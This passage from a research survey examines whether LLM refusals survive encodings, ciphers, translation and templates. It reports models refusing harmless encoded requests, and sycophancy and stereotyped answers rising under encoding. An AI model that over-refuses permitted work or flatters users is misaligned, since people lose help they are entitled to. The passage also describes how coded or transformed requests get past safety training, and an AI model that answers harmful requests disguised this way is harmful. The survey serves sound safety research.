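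Compositions with a high second score tended to have high accuracy. On handwriting, the first score showed no meaningful correlation with accuracy and predicted the second score poorly. Results on the other datasets were broadly similar, although plain training on the small object pictures showed a positive correlation. This suggests that a developer who measures invariance on single transformations may learn little about compositions, a gap that the error bound in the previous section left open.

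The evidence against invariance is weaker than the paper's title implies, because the penalty raised the measured invariance only a little. Mason and colleagues chose the penalty's weight based on accuracy on single distortions, which a heavy weight would have lowered. It is still unknown how a much more invariant network would perform on compositions.

The modular method also requires someone to specify which distortions are present, and it is sensitive to the order in which the modules run. Its accuracy varied a good deal between training runs, mainly because the procedure placed the modules at different points in the network. The placement hardly affected accuracy on single distortions but greatly affected accuracy on compositions, and in a second run the accuracy on faces was substantially worse. Mason and colleagues took their main results from the one run out of three that they considered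 most instructive. They also tried a chain of separate networks, each of which restores the picture itself. The chain did relatively poorly on pairs and triples of distortions but often beat all the other methods when more were combined, so their modules are probably not the best way to undo distortions.

### Functions applied one after another

Text allows a cleaner test because researchers can use functions that lose no information. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to apply functions to strings of six letters. Each prompt contained a string and the names of the functions to apply, in order. The simplest setting used six functions, each a random one-to-one mapping of the alphabet that always turned a given letter into the same other letter.

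Some of the models, which Pruthi and colleagues call direct, learned to write only the final string, while others learned to write the string after every step. Both kinds were trained on four-fifths of the possible sequences of transformations and tested on the rest. At depth two, there were 24 ordered pairs in training and six held out. At depth six, there were 576 sequences in training and 144 held out.

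The direct models learned their training sequences perfectly and applied them to new strings with 90% to 100% accuracy. They scored 0% on held-out sequences at every depth from two to six, while the step-by-step models were nearly perfect on the same sequences. Making the network four times as deep did not change the pattern.

Suppose the first function turns *a* into *m* and the second turns *m* into *t*, so the pair turns *a* into *t*. A direct model is shown only *a* and *t*, so it can memorise a separate 26-letter table for each training sequence. A new sequence then needs a table the model hasn't memorised. A step-by-step model needs only the six original tables, whatever order the functions are applied in.

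Direct models seemed to do much better in a second setting, where the functions were ordinary string operations such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels or finding the most frequent letter. But different sequences of these operations can compute the same function. For example, sorting after finding the most frequent letter gives the same result as sorting before, because a single letter is already in order, so a model that has learned one sequence has in effect learned the other.

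Pruthi and colleagues checked whether this explained the success. They linked any two sequences whose outputs agreed on at least 1% of 1,000 random strings, and put each linked group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The direct models' accuracy fell to near zero, then rose to roughly 80% as the researchers increased the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training. Gemma 3 1B, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on the same task, showed the same effect. So did Llama 3 8B when it predicted the output of real computer programs. Its accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data contained other programs that computed the same function, and improved little otherwise. The Llama result is less conclusive because real programs differ in many uncontrolled ways.

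The same mistake is easy to make when testing refusals. A held-out composition is a real test only if its overall effect is new. Shifting every letter three places along the alphabet and then five more is a composition of depth two, but it gives the same result as a single shift of eight places. A developer who had trained a model on all 25 shifts could test it on hundreds of pairs of shifts, see it refuse every time, and still not know whether refusal holds under composition. Likewise, reversing a text and then shifting its letters gives the same result as shifting first, so a model trained on one order has already seen the output of the other.

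### When positions and depth change

Step-by-step models did well on new sequences with the same number of functions as in training, but on longer or shorter sequences they did well only near that length. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this mainly to coverage. Changing the length also changes how often each function appears in each position and next to each neighbour.

They measured the shift at a given position as

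D = sum over functions f of p(f) · log [ p(f) / q(f) ],

where p(f) is how often f occupies that position in the test and q(f) is how often it does so in training. They then averaged over positions. If the frequencies match, D is zero. If two functions each fill a position half the time in the test, but 90% and 10% of the time in training, D is 0.51 with natural logarithms. If one of them never filled that position in training, D is infinite.

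As D rose, accuracy declined steadily for both kinds of model. A similar measure for neighbouring functions had less effect on the random mappings, where accuracy held until some pairs were completely absent from the training data.

Suppose every example in a developer's safety training data first puts the request into a story and then encodes the whole text. The data would contain both transformations together, but never a plain story with an encoded request inside it. The developer could find this gap by counting how often each transformation comes first or second, but not from its total count.

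Models that wrote out intermediate steps did not always use them. With the ordinary string operations, these models sometimes reached the correct final string after incorrect intermediate ones. This didn't happen with the random mappings, where no two sequences were equivalent and so the models had no shortcut to learn.

### Why an old label can require a new function

A random one-to-one mapping of the alphabet is a substitution cipher, which can disguise a message. Pruthi and colleagues do not discuss refusal, so applying their result to it is an inference, but the connection is close.

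Let j(x) be the right decision on a plain request x, and let T be a code. The right decision on a coded text y is then

j(T⁻¹(y)),

where T⁻¹ undoes the code. The possible labels are still "refuse" and "answer", and the coded balloon question deserves the same label as the plain one. But the function that leads from the letters to the label is different for every code. A shift of one place turns "balloon" into "cbmmppo", and a shift of two places turns it into "dcnnqqp". Whatever a model has learned about the first string is no help with the second unless it connects both to "balloon".

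To be invariant, meaning that its output stays the same, a model that goes straight from coded letters to a decision must learn a new computation for each code. Applying two codes in a row creates a third code, which requires another computation. A model that decodes first, like model B, needs only a way to undo each code.

If this is right, a model trained to refuse coded requests directly should refuse those in codes from its training data but fail on combinations that amount to new codes. Training it to decode requests first should generalize much better.

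The results of Pruthi and colleagues may not carry over to refusal. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole string was right, whereas refusal is a choice between two options. A model might make that choice from traces that survive encoding. For example, the double letters in "balloon" remain double letters in any substitution code. Such traces are weak evidence of harm, but they could raise accuracy above zero.

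The models were also tiny and trained only on these functions. A large language model may be able to decode a simple code internally, without writing out any steps. The argument is weaker for translation, because language models learn French from a huge amount of text about the same subjects as their English text, so they may already represent the two languages similarly.

### Codes that a model works out from examples

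Pruthi and colleagues gave their models the name of each function, but a user with a private code would have to explain it, perhaps through examples. Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, trained a small transformer to infer a substitution code from examples. Each prompt alternated coded letters with their plain equivalents and ended with a coded letter to decode. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and every prompt used a new one, so the model could not have memorised them.

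The transformer learned to decode under new keys, and its accuracy rose as the prompt supplied more example pairs. It did slightly better than a program that looked up the pairs already shown and guessed the rest from letter frequencies. It also worked on random letters, though it needed more examples. So a transformer can learn a procedure for a whole family of codes if training varies the key and the prompt contains enough information to recover it.

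This had limits with a harder code, the Vigenère cipher, in which a repeating keyword sets the shift for each letter. Korrapati and colleagues trained a model on 32-letter keywords, and it decoded perfectly after 32 examples. With 16-letter keywords it eventually reached high accuracy, but still needed 32 examples, twice as many as necessary. With 20-letter keywords it stayed near chance however many examples it had.

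The results differed because the procedure the model had learned still worked for a 16-letter keyword, which becomes a 32-letter keyword when written twice. That keyword was in effect a case from training, much like the equivalent sequences in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments. The 20-letter keyword was new because it does not repeat every 32 letters.

Varying the keyword length in training helped only partly. A model trained on keywords of 4 to 32 letters levelled off at about 70% accuracy, even with 1,535 examples in the prompt, while a simple search program reached 100% after 32 examples. The model had 9.5 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and Korrapati and colleagues suggest that a larger model or longer training might do better.

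Both experiments tested new keys for a familiar kind of code. Training on keys with varied letters did not teach the model to handle keys of a different length. The second level of novelty in refusal training, a new transformation of a known kind, may therefore be easy or hard depending on which property has changed.

### Learning to chain known steps

The step-by-step models in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments trained on correct intermediate results, which developers rarely have for every combination. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used 25 string functions with meaningless names to test whether a model can learn to chain familiar steps when it is trained only on whether its final answer is right.

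Llama 3.1 8B first learned what each function did on its own. In a second stage, it practised with functions from one half of the set, and it was then tested on compositions of functions from the other half. The prompts no longer explained the functions, so the model had to recall them. The second stage used either reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final strings, or rejection fine-tuning, in which the model produces many attempts and then learns to imitate the correct ones.

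Reinforcement learning on single functions brought a model's accuracy on them to about 90%. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy should solve about 81% of pairs by applying the functions in turn. It solved fewer than 25% of pairs and almost no compositions of three or more functions, so it could not reliably combine functions it could apply individually.

After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model solved 64% of unseen pairs, close to 30% of problems at depth three and 15% at depth four, although its training never went beyond depth two. Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs reached only 15% on unseen pairs and never more than 2.6% at depth three.

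The gain from reinforcement learning also transferred to another task. After practising compositions of string functions, the model solved 35% of fairly deep problems in Countdown, a number puzzle, without practising any composed Countdown problems. This transfer occurred only if the model had already learned the puzzle's individual steps.

Training on isolated skills also proved insufficient in other experiments. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on separate mathematical skills above 69%, but that models still failed in almost all cases when a solution required two of those skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compares training on single operations with training on combined ones, using data structures such as arrays and search trees, and also concludes that learning the skills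 in isolation is not enough.

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning contributes. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen two-part arithmetic problems during fine-tuning improved greatly when reinforcement learning moved on to problems with three to five parts. The same reinforcement learning had no effect on a model that had seen no two-part examples, even though it could do each part separately. In Ma and Anand's experiments on writing small programs, reported in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), the ability to compose came from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning preserved it but did not extend it to greater depths.

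*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used functions from Yuan and colleagues' experiment and found that reinforcement learning after fine-tuning substantially improved accuracy across depths. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning solved held-out problems that the original model rarely solved, even with many more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved performance early, but the gains then levelled off.

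Part of the disagreement may come from what the models could do before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so it has little effect if the model never succeeds. The model in Yuan and colleagues' experiment could solve some pairs before the reward had taught it to compose, whereas a model that has never seen any composition may fail every three-part problem. Training on easier compositions first, either in fine-tuning or at the start of reinforcement learning, could solve this.

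Ma and Anand found that a handful of training examples was enough if no shortcut could solve them, but ten times as many that allowed shortcuts had no effect. This fits Pruthi and colleagues' finding that models exploit compositions that reduce to something simpler. Two alphabet shifts amount to a single shift, so pairs of them would be poor training examples as well as a poor test.

For refusal, the results suggest that a developer should include some real compositions in training, and that imitating refusals may not be the best way for a model to learn from them. This conclusion is tentative because predicting a string and judging a request are different tasks. If practice on harmless compositions teaches a model to decode at depths its safety data didn't cover, the model could get better at reading disguised requests but no better at refusing them. The Countdown result is somewhat encouraging,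 though, because it shows that practice at chaining steps on one task can help on another.

### Variety, quantity and scale

A developer training on compositions can divide the training examples among many combinations or concentrate them on a few. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, tested this choice with models that draw simple pictures on request. A request might specify a colour and a shape, and the models had to draw combinations missing from their training data.

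Four shapes and eight colours give 32 combinations. Sethi and colleagues kept the total number of training images fixed and varied how many combinations they covered. Accuracy on the combinations left out of training rose with coverage, even though each covered combination had fewer images. Adding images without adding combinations brought no consistent gain. In further tests, accuracy was near 40% when each shape appeared in training with two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more.

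They also tried other pairs of properties. The table gives the accuracy for one property on combinations absent from training. In these experiments the number of images per combination stayed the same, so higher coverage also meant more data.

| Pair of properties | Property scored | 25% of combinations in training | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and shape | Shape | 13% | 55% | 100% |
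| Position and rotation | Rotation | 6% | 74% | 100% |
| Colour and count | Count | 38% | 38% | 97% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26% | 51% | 72% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13% | 14% | 10% |

Covering more combinations helped with most pairs, but not with the one in the last row, where the models usually drew objects that touched and merged.

When a request specified a position outside the training range, the models also got familiar properties wrong. In a model that controlled four properties, shape accuracy fell from 100% to 32%, while colour accuracy stayed at 100%. An unfamiliar transformation might similarly disrupt a model's handling of a familiar one, so a model that refuses a request in French might fail to refuse it when the French text is also in an unfamiliar encoding.

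Evidence from image recognition also supports this. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of data separately from its diversity and concluded that diversity drives generalisation to new combinations.

Complete labels also matter. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained image generators on descriptions that sometimes left out a property of the picture. When each property was missing 10% of the time, the models typically failed to combine properties in new ways. Refusal data are normally labelled only with whether to refuse, so the model has to discover which transformations are present. Farid and colleagues also found that models that predict continuous values combined properties better than models that predict discrete tokens. Language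 models predict discrete tokens, but the paper's evidence on language is preliminary.

Larger networks can generalize better to new combinations if the training data are varied enough. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built large families of artificial tasks, each combining a few modules from a shared set. They described each task to an ordinary neural network and trained it on a fraction of the family, in some cases 1% or less. Larger networks and more training tasks both improved performance on the held-out tasks, and the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the size of the family. In one family of 16 modules taken up to three at a time, the networks' predictions accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs for each of the six ways the researchers described the tasks.

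Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can approximate every task in such a family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising the tasks one by one would require a number of neurons that grows exponentially with the number of modules per task. The proof does not show that training will find the smaller, general solution.

These results depend on which modules appear in training and how they are combined. A network can't learn a module that never appears in training. For this family of tasks, the modules also must not split into groups that are never combined with each other. Safety data that combined translations only with other translations, and encodings only with other encodings, would fail this second condition.

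These findings are more encouraging than the 0% that Pruthi and colleagues' direct models scored after training on four-fifths of all sequences. The most likely explanation is that the parts combine differently. In a picture, changing a shape's colour doesn't change the shape, and Redhardt and colleagues' modules combine by addition. The string functions, however, are nested, so the effect of the second on the original letters depends on the first.

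Disguised requests can be of either kind. Making a question more formal and placing it in a story change fairly separate features of the text, and training on a broad sample of such pairs may be enough. If the six-partner threshold from the coloured shapes applied to 20 such transformations, a developer would need about 120 of the 380 ordered pairs. Encodings applied one after another are nested, and the experiments suggest that even very broad coverage of these can fail unless the model works through the steps.

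## How well trained refusals survive a change of form

The networks in those experiments began with no knowledge of their task, whereas a commercial language model already refuses harmful requests in plain English. Li and colleagues tested whether such refusals carry over when a model learns to read a new form. They taught models a code and measured what still worked in it.

### Teaching a model a code

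Li and colleagues chose a letter-substitution code, which is simple and exactly reversible. The models could not use it at first, so the experiment began with an adaptation phase. The researchers fine-tuned four small open models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on coded material. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, they put a long block of coded examples in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. In the main runs, a tenth of the examples paired a harmful request with a harmful answer.

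They then gave each model 100 harmful requests and 100 questions from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, science and arithmetic. Every item appeared once in plain English and once in code. The researchers turned coded replies back into English before scoring them, and counted a reply as harmful only if two judge models both rated it at least 3 out of 5 for harm.

| Model | How it learned the code | Harmful answers, plain | Harmful answers, coded |
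|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Fine-tuning | 13.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning | 3.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 7B | Fine-tuning | 18.7% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuning | 3.7% | 67.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Fine-tuning | 80.3% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Examples in the prompt | 2.3% | 43.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Examples in the prompt | 0.0% | 12.0% |

Task scores mostly stayed close to their plain-English levels when the questions were encoded. GPT-4.1 mini lost about 10 points on general knowledge but did slightly better on science and arithmetic. Gemini lost at most 7 points on any test. Mistral shows no gap in refusals between plain and encoded requests because it answered most harmful requests even in plain English.

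Exam questions don't resemble harmful requests, so Li and colleagues also wrote a similar harmless request for each harmful one. For example, they paired a request for a how-to article on trafficking endangered species with a request for one on protecting them. GPT-4.1 mini carried out 99.0% of the harmless requests in plain English and 98.3% in code, while Llama 3 8B carried out 91.7% in plain English and 87.3% in code. The models could understand and carry out this kind of request in code, but they had largely stopped refusing the harmful ones.

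The result also held for other codes and a larger model. Two other substitution codes gave similar gaps in Llama 3 8B. Text reversal, tested on Gemini, raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.0% to 23.3% with little loss in task performance. Llama 3 70B's rate of harmful answers rose from 2% to 63%. The gap was much smaller in three-turn conversations, where the rate for Llama 3 8B, adapted only on harmless material, rose from 12.7% to 15.3%.

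Other trained behaviour also weakened. One test measured flattery by counting how often the model sided with the user's stated opinion against the reference answer. Gemini did so in 52.0% of cases in plain English and 68.7% in code, and GPT-4.1 mini in 56.0% and 70.3%. Another test asked questions about two people without giving enough information to answer, and counted how often the model picked the stereotyped answer anyway. That rate rose from 2.0% to 15.7% in Gemini and from 7.3% to 28.7% in GPT-4.1 mini. Some of this rise could come from poorer reading, since a model that overlooks the lack of evidence will guess. Still, the results suggest that the problem is not limited to refusal.

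### Did the adaptation itself remove the refusals?

Because the main runs taught the models to give harmful answers in code, Li and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B on harmless material alone. The model then gave harmful answers to 1.7% of plain requests and 40.3% of coded ones. Raising the share of harmful training examples to a fifth increased the coded rate to 79.7% but the plain rate to only 5.3%. Harmful examples thus account for a good part of the headline figures, but the gap between plain and coded requests appears even without them.

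In one run where the researchers sorted the replies by type, the model complied 41% of the time, refused 10% of the time and gave unclear replies 49% of the time, so the 40.3% does not mean that it refused the other 60%.

The commercial models also showed a gap when the prompt contained no harmful examples. Gemini's rate rose from 1% to 11%, far less than in the main run. Claude's rose from 0% to 28%, more than the 12% it reached with harmful examples. Perhaps the harmful examples made Claude more likely to refuse everything that followed, though the experiment can't show this.

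Another possibility is that fine-tuning weakens refusal in general. The results on plain English requests largely rule this out for Llama, whose rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 1.7% after the harmless-only training. But GPT-4.1 mini's rate on plain requests rose from 0% to 13.3% in the main run, so its refusals had weakened somewhat in English as well.

A low rate on plain requests doesn't rule out a narrower explanation. In the harmless-only training, every coded request came with an answer, so the model may have learned to answer coded text. Its refusals may have failed for that reason rather than because they were tied to English wording.

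Li and colleagues added the same set of refusals to Llama's training in two ways, with the refused requests either in plain English or in code. After training on the English version, the model still gave harmful answers to 38.3% of coded requests. The coded version reduced this to 8.3%, and task scores stayed about the same. So more practice at refusing in English did not help, but a modest number of refusals in code did. Both explanations predict this. Training a model only to translate between English and the code, without answering any questions, would help to tell them apart.

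The 8.3% is encouraging for augmentation, but it covers only the easiest of the four levels of novelty, new requests under a known transformation. The task questions also could not show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless coded requests that resemble harmful ones.

Making the model decode first also restored much of the refusal. In the main experiments, the fine-tuned models wrote out the plain question before solving a coded task, but not before answering a harmful request. When Llama had to write out every request in English before replying, its harmful answers to coded requests fell from 40.3% to 14.3%. In Gemma they fell from 49.3% to 20.7%, close to its 17.7% on plain requests. The imaginary model B works in roughly this way. The size of the gap therefore depends on the format of the reply, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. But the gap remained when the models wrote out neither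 the tasks nor the harmful requests.

The samples are large enough to support the main finding. With 100 requests, chance can move a rate near 50% by about ten points in either direction, and most of the gaps are several times that size. Extending the harmful set to 300 requests changed the coded rates by less than five points, but the added requests were rewordings of the original 100 and covered no new subjects. A human reader agreed with the automatic labels on 93% of 300 replies from GPT-4.1 mini.

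The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The small open models date from 2024, and Claude 4 Sonnet already had successors when Li and colleagues ran the commercial tests in April 2026. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, answered the coded prompts with empty replies marked as refusals. GPT-5.3 Instant gave harmful answers to only 1% of coded requests, and 70% of its replies were refusals in ordinary English. Developers had released even stronger models by December 2026, so the percentages show what can happen when a model learns a new form but don't measure how often current systems fail.

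### When a model can only partly read a request

If harmful answers depend on decoding, they should disappear as the text becomes unreadable. In the noise tests mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues gradually increased the corruption. The table shows Llama 3 8B's arithmetic score and its rate of harmful answers for two of the three kinds of noise.

| Noise level | Deletion: arithmetic | Deletion: harmful answers | Insertion: arithmetic | Insertion: harmful answers |
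|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 64% | 60% | 66% |
| 10% | 52% | 54% | 55% | 67% |
| 15% | 41% | 52% | 35% | 58% |
| 20% | 19% | 18% | 10% | 61% |
| 30% | 2% | 6% | 0% | 45% |
| 40% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 36% |

Deleting characters lowered the two rates together, and replacing characters had much the same effect. Insertion was the exception, probably because it keeps all the original characters in order.

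The researchers had a person sort the outputs at 30% insertion to check that the judges had not misread gibberish. Of the replies to harmful requests, 37% followed the instruction coherently and another 7% were partly relevant. For the harmless twins, the figures were 28% and 12%. The model could still follow simple open-ended instructions, harmful or not, when it could no longer pass an exam. Harmless twins therefore measure decoding ability better than exam questions do for free-text requests.

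### Forms that models can already read

Rewording and translation need no adaptation phase, which removes the main doubt about Li and colleagues' results. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial and open models on 370 harmful requests, each in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They prepared every version in advance, so all the models received the same text.

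Average rates of harmful answers barely changed. GPT-4o, for instance, gave harmful answers to 5.4% of the original requests and to between 4.3% and 7.0% of the requests in each altered form. Only one of the 20 comparisons between an altered form and the original showed a clear increase, for GPT-4o mini in Chinese, and several showed a decrease.

But different requests failed in different forms. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 12.4% of the requests in at least one form, more than twice its rate on the originals. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate rose from 14.9% to 27.8%. Across the five models, between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording but a harmful one in some other form, which a test that reports only averages will miss.

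Five attempts give a model more chances to fail than one, so Zhou and colleagues also sent the original wording five times to two of the models. The replies varied in wording, but no verdict changed from safe to unsafe in 370 requests. They ran all the tests at a setting that minimises randomness, so ordinary use would add some variation. The main weakness is in the indirect questions, since a judge model rated only 82% of them as keeping the original intent. Leaving out versions that had lost it hardly changed the totals.

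Responses to harmless requests were about as unstable. Zhou and colleagues tested 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and found that between 6% and 18% were answered in the original wording but refused in some other form. The harmless prompts covered different subjects from the harmful ones, so the two ranges are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a change of form can change a borderline decision in either direction.

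### Refusing the form instead of the harm

Encoded text can push refusals much further in the wrong direction. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. They replaced letters with look-alike characters and placed the text in a template stating that it was encoded and asking the model to work with the encoding. The models could read the encoded text, with decoding scores between 88% and 98%.

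In plain English, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. When the requests were encoded, it refused 99% of both. Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of the encoded harmful requests but only 30% of the harmless ones. A test that used only harmful requests would have rated Llama slightly safer, even though its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful.

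To capture this, Zhang and colleagues subtract one refusal rate from the other:

harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests.

A perfect model has a harm gap of 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing has a harm gap of 0. Encoding cut Llama's harm gap from 0.82 to 0.00 and Qwen's from 0.81 to 0.61.

These models refused most encoded requests without any special training in the encoding, whereas Li and colleagues' models, which were fine-tuned on coded examples with answers, answered most coded requests. The results suggest that an unusual form can become a cue for refusing or for answering, depending on what accompanied it in training. This is an inference across different models and codes, and no single experiment has tested it.

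The same model can refuse too many harmless requests in one encoding and too few harmful ones in another. Zhang and colleagues tried a second character substitution, which three of the four models could read perfectly. In this form, Tülu 3 8B refused only 44% of the harmful requests, against 95% in plain English, and 6% of the harmless ones. With the look-alike characters, it had refused 93% of the harmful requests and 48% of the harmless ones. The low refusal rate under the second substitution supports Li and colleagues' finding without any adaptation phase, although a reply that isn't a refusal is not necessarily harmful. Mistral 7B could not read the second substitution at all and refused every request written in it, so a failure to decode can produce a refusal as well as a confused reply.

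Further training on ordinary data made Tülu 3 better at telling harmful encoded requests from harmless ones, but it remained worse at this than with plain requests. The model is available in versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Between the first and last of these versions, refusals of plain harmless requests dropped from 45% to 16%, and the harm gap rose from 0.55 to 0.80. For requests in look-alike characters, refusals of harmless ones dropped from 79% to 48%, and the harm gap rose from 0.20 to 0.46. The harm gap therefore rose by about the same amount for both kinds of request, and the difference between them hardly changed. Refusals of encoded harmful requests slipped from 99% to 94%, so a test without harmless requests would not have shown the improvement.

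The clearest case of refusal by form alone comes from a filter placed in front of a model. Maskey and colleagues ran their decoding test, with 78 harmless texts and 100 harmful instructions for each code, on GPT-4o with and without a perplexity filter, which blocks text that looks statistically improbable. Without the filter, GPT-4o exactly restored 90% of the harmless texts and 76% of the harmful instructions in a simple letter-shift code. With the filter, those rates fell to 10% and 6%. The filter did not affect Morse code, for which the rates were 90% and 86%.

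The models, all from 2024, sometimes responded to the meaning of the encoded text in these tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 99% of harmless letter-shifted texts but only 64% of harmful instructions, and 95% and 61% in Morse code. GPT-4o decoded harmless and harmful Morse texts equally often. Maskey and colleagues believe refusal explains Claude's lower scores. If so, Claude detected harm through two quite different codes. They nevertheless consider these refusals mistaken, because decoding a question does not answer it. They think the model should decode the text and withhold only the harmful answer.

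### How stock phrases become triggers

Ordinary wording can set off refusals in the same way that an unusual encoding can. Xue and colleagues call harmless words "refusal triggers" when a model links them to refusal because they appear around harmful content in its training data.

Their experiment with harmless versions of harmful training requests, described earlier, showed the effect in the model's replies. They also looked for it in the model's internal activations. For each harmless question in a separate test set, they averaged its similarity to the triggers it most resembled. Questions that the model refused were closer to the triggers than questions that it answered. This is a correlation, but it fits the drop in refusals as the wording moved further from the training requests.

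The explanation suggests balancing refusals with harmless examples that contain the triggers. Developers usually use general harmless examples, which rarely contain them. Xue and colleagues started from a Llama 3 model without safety training and compared about 22,000 general examples with 248 harmless versions of the harmful requests, each with a helpful answer.

| Test | Before training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
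|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database questions refused | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Harmless requests on sensitive themes refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

With general examples, the model refused nearly every arithmetic problem. With a much smaller set of matched examples, it refused almost none, but it still refused more than half of the harmless requests on sensitive themes. It also answered more of the harmful requests. The tradeoff was steeper under reinforcement learning, where refusals on the sensitive themes fell from 67% to 18% while harmful answers on SORRY-Bench rose from 8% to 25%. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they would have counted a refusal in unusual words as an answer.

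When the researchers made the harmless examples less similar to the harmful ones, refusals of ordinary user questions rose from 21% to 60%, and harmful answers fell from 8% to 4%.

The same reasoning should apply to encodings, though Xue and colleagues did not test them. If a developer adds reversed text to the training data only in harmful requests, the model can learn to treat reversal itself as a trigger for refusal. Adding reversed recipes might not prevent this, because the model could still learn to refuse any reversed text on a sensitive topic. Reversed harmless requests on the same topics would match the harmful ones more closely.

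### From one transformation to two

Li and colleagues applied one code at a time, and Zhou and colleagues mostly used a single rewording or translation, so their results are only indirect evidence about combined transformations. If a refusal fails under one unfamiliar transformation, there is little reason to expect it to hold under two.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of depth. They tested plain requests, unaltered requests in a template, and encoded requests in a template. The template is added framing, so these conditions have depth zero, one and two. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless requests refused. Its figures come from a separate run, so they differ slightly from those above.

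| Model | Plain | Template only | Template and changed characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 / 10 | 99 / 83 | 98 / 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93 / 11 | 92 / 12 | 88 / 33 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 96 / 16 | 98 / 46 | 93 / 50 |
| Mistral 7B | 37 / 1 | 60 / 12 | 91 / 64 |

The template alone caused most of Llama's loss. It had no effect on Qwen, whose loss came entirely from the changed characters. In Mistral, the template increased the harm gap from 0.36 to 0.48, and the changed characters then reduced it to 0.27. The effect of a second transformation therefore can't be predicted from the effect of the first, or from its effect on another model.

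The design does not fully test composition because no condition changes the characters without also using a template. It therefore cannot show whether the combined effect is larger than the separate effects would predict. It also does not control for which transformations the models had seen in training. No 2026 evaluation appears to stack more transformations while also measuring how well models can decode the request at each depth.

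Readers would need the decoding scores to interpret the results of such an evaluation. Suppose a model decodes 95% of requests at depth one and gives harmful answers to 30%, but at depth three decodes only 50% and gives harmful answers to 20%. The attack success rate has fallen by a third, but if the model can answer only the requests it decodes, the share of decoded requests that get harmful answers has risen from about 32% to 40%. Reporting only the attack success rate would make depth look protective when refusals had become less reliable.

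*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) measures decoding in a separate pass, in which the model only has to write out the decoded text. An inexact copy normally counts if its characters closely match the original and it shares at least 60% of the original's main words. The word requirement is needed because two requests with the same opening can look 90% alike even when the part that matters is missing. An evaluation across encoding depths would also need matched harmless requests at every depth, to measure both decoding and over-refusal.

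## Training a model to treat a transformed request like the plain one

Adding refusals written in Li and colleagues' code to Llama 3 8B's training data greatly reduced its harmful answers in that code. This kind of augmentation covers a form that the developer has anticipated. Experiments with languages best show how far such training generalizes to forms it leaves out, because there are many languages and researchers can train on only some of them.

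### Refusals learned in one language

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built RefusEU, a collection of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They used 2,889 requests per language for training and 1,400 for testing, 100 for each of 14 kinds of harm.

The researchers started from two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, whose refusals other developers had disabled. Those developers had found the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then deleted that direction from the model's computation. The researchers then used preference training to restore the refusals, with data in English only, in six widely used languages, in all 12 languages, or in all except English. The table shows the percentage of harmful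 requests that drew harmful answers, omitting the six-language runs.

| Model and training data | English | Slovak | Slovenian | Latvian | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 0.6 | 12.2 | 33.7 | 34.6 | 10.3 |
| 8B, refusals disabled | 74.7 | 62.1 | 58.2 | 53.9 | 59.4 |
| 8B, English only | 0.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| 8B, all 12 languages | 1.2 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 3.5 |
| 8B, all except English | 2.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
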